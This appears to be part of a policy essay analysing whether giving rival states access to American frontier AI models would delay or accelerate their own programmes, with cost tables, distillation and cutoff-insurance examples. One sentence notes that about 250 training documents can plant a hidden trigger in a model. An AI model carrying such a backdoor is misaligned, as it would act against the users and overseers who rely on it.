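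Jamison argues that the leading models improve because users supply data and feedback, and because other companies build software around the models. A Chinese company that built its products on Claude would provide these benefits, along with its money, to Anthropic instead of Moonshot.

Access could also make a national programme look wasteful. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs close to $40 billion. A finance ministry could reasonably ask why the country should spend so much to duplicate something it can rent. Free GPS similarly made plans for other navigation systems look wasteful.

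Renting also makes it easier to wait. Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. Over two years that is three halvings, which reduces the requirement to

½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛

A state with access could use American models for two years, then train a model as good as today's best with an eighth of the computing power. By then better models would exist, and the state might decide to wait again.

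This argument is strongest for a rival that does not yet have good models of its own. China already has several capable developers. Lohn thinks they are competing to reach as many users as possible with cheap, good-enough models, while American companies race to build the most capable ones. A better American model would not attract customers who mainly want a low price or a model they can run on their own computers.

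### How access could speed a rival up

The same access could help a rival's developers build their own models, most directly through distillation. Lohn writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company, have all accused China of training models on their outputs. Michael Kratsios, who heads science policy at the White House, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Moonshot attributes the model's improvement mainly to its own architectural changes, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026).

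Fable 5 had little time to contribute to Kimi K3. Because of the June order, it had been available for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. That might have been enough time to refine a nearly finished model, but hardly enough to train one from the start. Moonshot could have been distilling older American models for much longer.

American companies and security agencies then stepped up their efforts against distillation. Chinese developers released only smaller, cheaper models from late July until K3.1 Pro appeared in October. 佘 sees K3.1 Pro as a counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. The model is some evidence against that claim, but Moonshot may have used outputs it had collected before the crackdown, and the lack of larger releases in the preceding months is consistent with dependence on distillation. Just Security cites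 estimates that the United States has about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. It also cites a suggestion from the Brookings Institution that distillation may partly explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones despite this gap.

Chinese developers already get some access through hidden accounts, so an official offer would add only what those accounts can't provide. It might even reduce distillation, because a company with a legal account would have something to lose if it were caught. But legal customers could send far more requests, and a provider can't easily tell whether a customer is reading the answers or saving them to train a model.

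Access would help with research too. Engineers can use a frontier model to write training software, find mistakes in it and analyse experiments, and a provider would struggle to distinguish this from ordinary programming. But the savings are limited. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that research staff make up a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model, and chips half to two-thirds. If staff account for a third of the cost and AI lets them do the same work in half the time, the total falls by only a sixth, and the company still needs the chips.

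Depending on a foreign model can give a country a reason to build its own. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that when the whole world relies on a capability that one state controls, even that state's friends will duplicate it, "because assurances are never fully credible". After the American order of June 2026, Axios reported more calls for AI sovereignty (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*). An official from the United Arab Emirates, an American partner, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy".

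This motive grows as people use the foreign model more. Suppose a cutoff would cost a country $20 billion in the first year of access, and $100 billion once its banks, hospitals and factories rely on the model. If the chance of a cutoff is 5 per cent a year, the expected loss rises from $1 billion to $5 billion a year. Access could therefore make a domestic programme seem less urgent at first and more urgent later.

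### Why the offer might make no difference

Access would have little effect on a government that had already decided to build its own models, or that refused the offer. China kept working on BeiDou while it was a partner in Galileo, and more recently discouraged its companies from buying American AI chips.

China has reasons to refuse besides the risk of a cutoff. As Lohn notes, a model can reflect its designers' worldview, and researchers have shown that as few as 250 documents in the training data can plant a hidden trigger. The Chinese government controls what Chinese developers' models may output, so it is unlikely to let the public freely use an American one. Americans have a similar worry about Chinese models, which, according to Just Security, repeat the Communist Party's positions on subjects such as Tiananmen Square.

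Beijing could refuse the offer without stopping its companies from using American models covertly, as they do now. The offer may also become less likely. MacCarthy describes both governments as moving towards deciding who may use their countries' most capable models.

### When a domestic programme is still worth its cost

Suppose a country without access to foreign AI spends $10 billion a year on its own AI programme and gets benefits worth $40 billion, so it gains by building.

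With access, its companies and ministries get those benefits from the foreign model. The domestic programme now provides only insurance against a cutoff, plus some military value, M, because the armed forces need models that no foreigner can watch or switch off. If the chance of a cutoff is 5 per cent a year and it would cost the country $100 billion, the insurance is worth

0.05 × $100 billion = $5 billion a year

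The country builds only if 5 + M is greater than 10, so M has to exceed $5 billion. In this case access has removed most of the reason to build.

Now suppose that distillation and research assistance cut the programme's cost to $4 billion. The insurance alone is worth more than that, so the country builds even if M is zero. Other assumptions give results in between:

| With access | Cost of programme | Value of insurance | Country builds if |
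|---|---|---|---|
| No saving | $10 billion | $5 billion | M exceeds $5 billion |
| Small saving | $8 billion | $5 billion | M exceeds $3 billion |
| Large saving | $4 billion | $5 billion | M is zero or more |
| No saving, 1% chance of cutoff | $10 billion | $1 billion | M exceeds $9 billion |
| No saving, 10% chance of cutoff | $10 billion | $10 billion | M is above zero |

A fall in cost from $10 billion to $4 billion is a lot to assume. Even if staff made up half the cost and AI did all their work for free, the programme would still cost $5 billion. To reach $4 billion, distillation would also have to save a good deal of computing power.

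In the same example, if M is $15 billion, the country builds with or without access, and any saving from access makes its programme cheaper. Access could slow such a country only by taking so many customers from its developers that the programme ran short of money.

The calculation leaves out jobs and prestige, which helped sustain Galileo after its commercial case collapsed. It also assumes that the domestic model could fully replace the foreign one. If that model prevented only 60 per cent of the loss from a cutoff, the insurance would be worth $3 billion, and M would have to exceed $7 billion.

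### How a provider can gain by limiting its own power

A provider can influence how likely its customers think a cutoff is. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, show mathematically why reassuring them may benefit the provider. In their basic model, a dominant country, the hegemon, supplies a financial service such as a payment system to the rest of the world. Banks in the other countries can combine this service with a domestic alternative. The hegemon's service becomes more useful as more banks around the world adopt it, and each domestic service becomes more useful as more banks in that country adopt it.

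Governments move first, by taxing or subsidising their banks' use of the two services. The hegemon then tells each bank to meet its demands or lose the service. In simplified form, a bank agrees if

V − T ≥ V₀

where V is its profit with the hegemon's service, V₀ is its profit without it, and T is what the hegemon demands. The hegemon asks for as much as the bank will accept, so T = V − V₀ and the bank is left with V₀.

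Suppose a bank earns 100 with the foreign service and 60 without it. The hegemon demands 40, which leaves the bank no better off than if it had refused. The bank's use of the foreign service has also kept business away from the domestic one. If the government banned the foreign service, more banks would use the domestic one, which would then work better, and each bank might earn 70. So the government bans it, and the hegemon gets nothing. When every country does the same, they all lose the benefits of a shared system.

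The hegemon can avoid this by committing in advance to take only a small share of V. If the share is 10 per cent, the bank pays 10 and keeps 90, which is more than the 70 it would earn under a ban. The government therefore lets its banks use the service, and the hegemon earns 10 instead of nothing. With these numbers, any share below 30 per cent would leave both sides better off than a ban.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon's power rises steeply as it approaches full control of a supply. Controlling 95 per cent of an input gives it far more power than controlling 85 per cent, because the extra 10 per cent available elsewhere can be enough for a medium-sized country to resist. In AI, Chinese models with published weights already give many countries an alternative. The United States therefore has less power over them than its technical lead suggests, and it could lose much of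 what remains by making a careless threat.

The model fits AI only partly. Its basic version produces the extreme result of complete separation, but the general version predicts only a tendency toward it. The model also relies on users gaining from a shared system, and those gains matter much less in AI than in payments.

Applying the model to a rival raises a bigger problem. In the basic version, the hegemon threatens a cutoff to extract payment. China also has to fear cutoffs that it could not prevent by paying, such as one during a war or one like the June 2026 order, which made no demand of foreign users. And if the United States cares more about keeping China weak than about revenue, selling China a useful service has a drawback that the basic model leaves out.

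### Notice periods, treaties and shared control

Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to seek contracts with notice periods, advance consultation, and published criteria for restrictions. Notice makes a cutoff less damaging but no less likely. If a warning let the country in the earlier example move half its work to other models, the loss would fall to $50 billion, the insurance would be worth $2.5 billion, and M would have to exceed $7.5 billion to justify building.

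A contract with OpenAI or Anthropic could not guarantee that notice, because a government order would override it. The American government would have to make the promise itself, and would probably insist on an exception for emergencies. For China, the most important emergency is a war with the United States, so the guarantee would fail when China most needed it. A long notice period would also give Chinese developers time to collect as many of the model's outputs as they could.

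A treaty would make the promise more formal, but the United States withdrew from its nuclear agreement with Iran and could withdraw from this one. China would have more reason to trust a treaty if breaking it hurt the United States. For example, the two countries could link access to American AI models with Chinese exports of industrial materials, so that either could retaliate if the other cut off supply. That would protect China only as long as the United States needed the materials.

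Quality would be harder to guarantee than access. Goldstein and Salib object to sharing because the United States could promise its best model and secretly keep a better one. A user of an API can test its answers but can't inspect models the provider hasn't released. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says firm commitments to share the benefits of AI are probably technically infeasible, and looks at softer pledges instead.

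The United States made its GPS promise more believable by buying satellites that could not add the deliberate error. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to give a copy of the model's weights to a neutral custodian, who would release them to China if the United States cut off access. China could then keep using the model, provided it had enough chips to run it. (Moonshot recommends at least 64 for Kimi K3.) But the United States would have to trust the custodian to keep the weights secret, and would give up most of the control that made API access attractive to it.

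Goldstein and Salib's proposal would go further by sharing control. It would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one into a joint laboratory, with money from both governments. Each country would get its own version of the laboratory's model, and they would split the computing power for running it roughly equally, so neither could easily cut the other off. But the plan works only while the joint laboratory is the best in the world, and each government would still be tempted to run a better one in secret. Putting most of the two countries' researchers and chips into the joint laboratory would make that harder, but the governments would still need a way to check for secret laboratories.

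*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses shared control among American allies, possibly with each decision requiring every member's agreement. It also notes that after the Second World War, Britain and Canada lost their say over the atomic bomb and could not get access to it. A vote is worth little if another member holds the technology and can ignore the result. China also has reason to doubt such arrangements, since the Europeans kept it off the body that was to own Galileo.

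The United States shared permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, according to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). RAND thinks earlier contact between the two countries helped. The locks made both countries safer. Because the United States could not take back the knowledge once it had shared it, Moscow did not have to rely on a promise of continued supply, as Beijing would if it used American AI through an API.

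### Companies, ministries and armed forces in China

Chinese companies that use AI but do not develop it would probably accept the offer. Many have already made an effort to reach Claude, and could return to a Chinese model if they lost it. In a separate paper, Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a hegemon can exploit its position with private firms because its demands may burden a firm only a little and still be worth a lot to the hegemon. A Chinese company might, for example, agree to stop using a domestic model in return for a better American one. Beijing would have reason to forbid such a deal even if the company was happy with it.

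For Chinese developers such as Moonshot, the offer would bring both more competition and a better research tool. The United States could try to keep the competition without aiding their research by serving every Chinese company except AI developers. This would be hard to enforce, because a developer could buy access through another company, and large firms such as Alibaba both use AI and develop it.

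Civilian ministries would be more cautious than companies, because an American provider could read their requests and its model's answers might contradict official positions. They might use an American model to translate public documents or check ordinary software, but these tasks hardly require a model three months ahead of China's own.

The armed forces could not rely on the offer. The American government would probably exclude them, and any access they had would end as soon as a war began. In the earlier example, M would stay the same however generous the terms for civilians were. Just Security notes that the Chinese military has already adopted Chinese models. Access to American models could weaken the military's suppliers by taking their civilian customers, but Beijing could prevent this by limiting access or paying the suppliers more.

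For China, then, open access looks more likely to speed up domestic models than to delay them. The military would still need domestic models, most users would gain only a modest improvement, and developers would get a more reliable source of research help and outputs to train on. The speedup would probably be small, because developers already have some covert access and are still short of chips. Stricter limits on developers would reduce it further but would not cause much delay.

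### States without a frontier programme

Most states can't build a frontier model whatever the United States offers them. Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country besides the United States and China has a credible path to doing so independently. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, for example, draws about 5 megawatts of power, and a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much. They recommend cheaper measures:

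| Measure | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that can run open-weight or licensed models | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of access to a foreign model |
| Adapting open-weight models to national languages and needs | Less than $10 million per model | Neglect by foreign developers |
| Testing models and training people to run them | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

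These measures weaken the case for a full national programme. Suppose that a country keeps a Chinese open-weight model ready on its own computers, and that this reduces the loss from an American cutoff from $100 billion to $30 billion. The insurance from a full programme is then worth only

0.05 × $30 billion = $1.5 billion a year

M would have to exceed $8.5 billion to justify spending $10 billion.

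For such a state, American access mainly affects whose models it uses. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told a panel after the June order that much of the world would probably lean towards Chinese open-weight models, Axios reported. But as Sharma points out, those countries would still depend on China for each new version.

Sharma compares this with Ethiopia's telephone network. In 2006 the Chinese company ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in state credit to build it, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it divided the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Some developers in Southeast Asia hedge similarly by basing their regional models on both American and Chinese ones. *Sovereign AI* (2025) recommends that countries such as India choose how much to rely on foreign models, chips and research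 instead of trying to eliminate their dependence.

An American offer could persuade a rival of this kind to postpone a national programme, but that programme was unlikely to reach the frontier anyway. The offer's larger effect would be to take customers from Chinese suppliers, though the rival could still keep a Chinese model as a backup.
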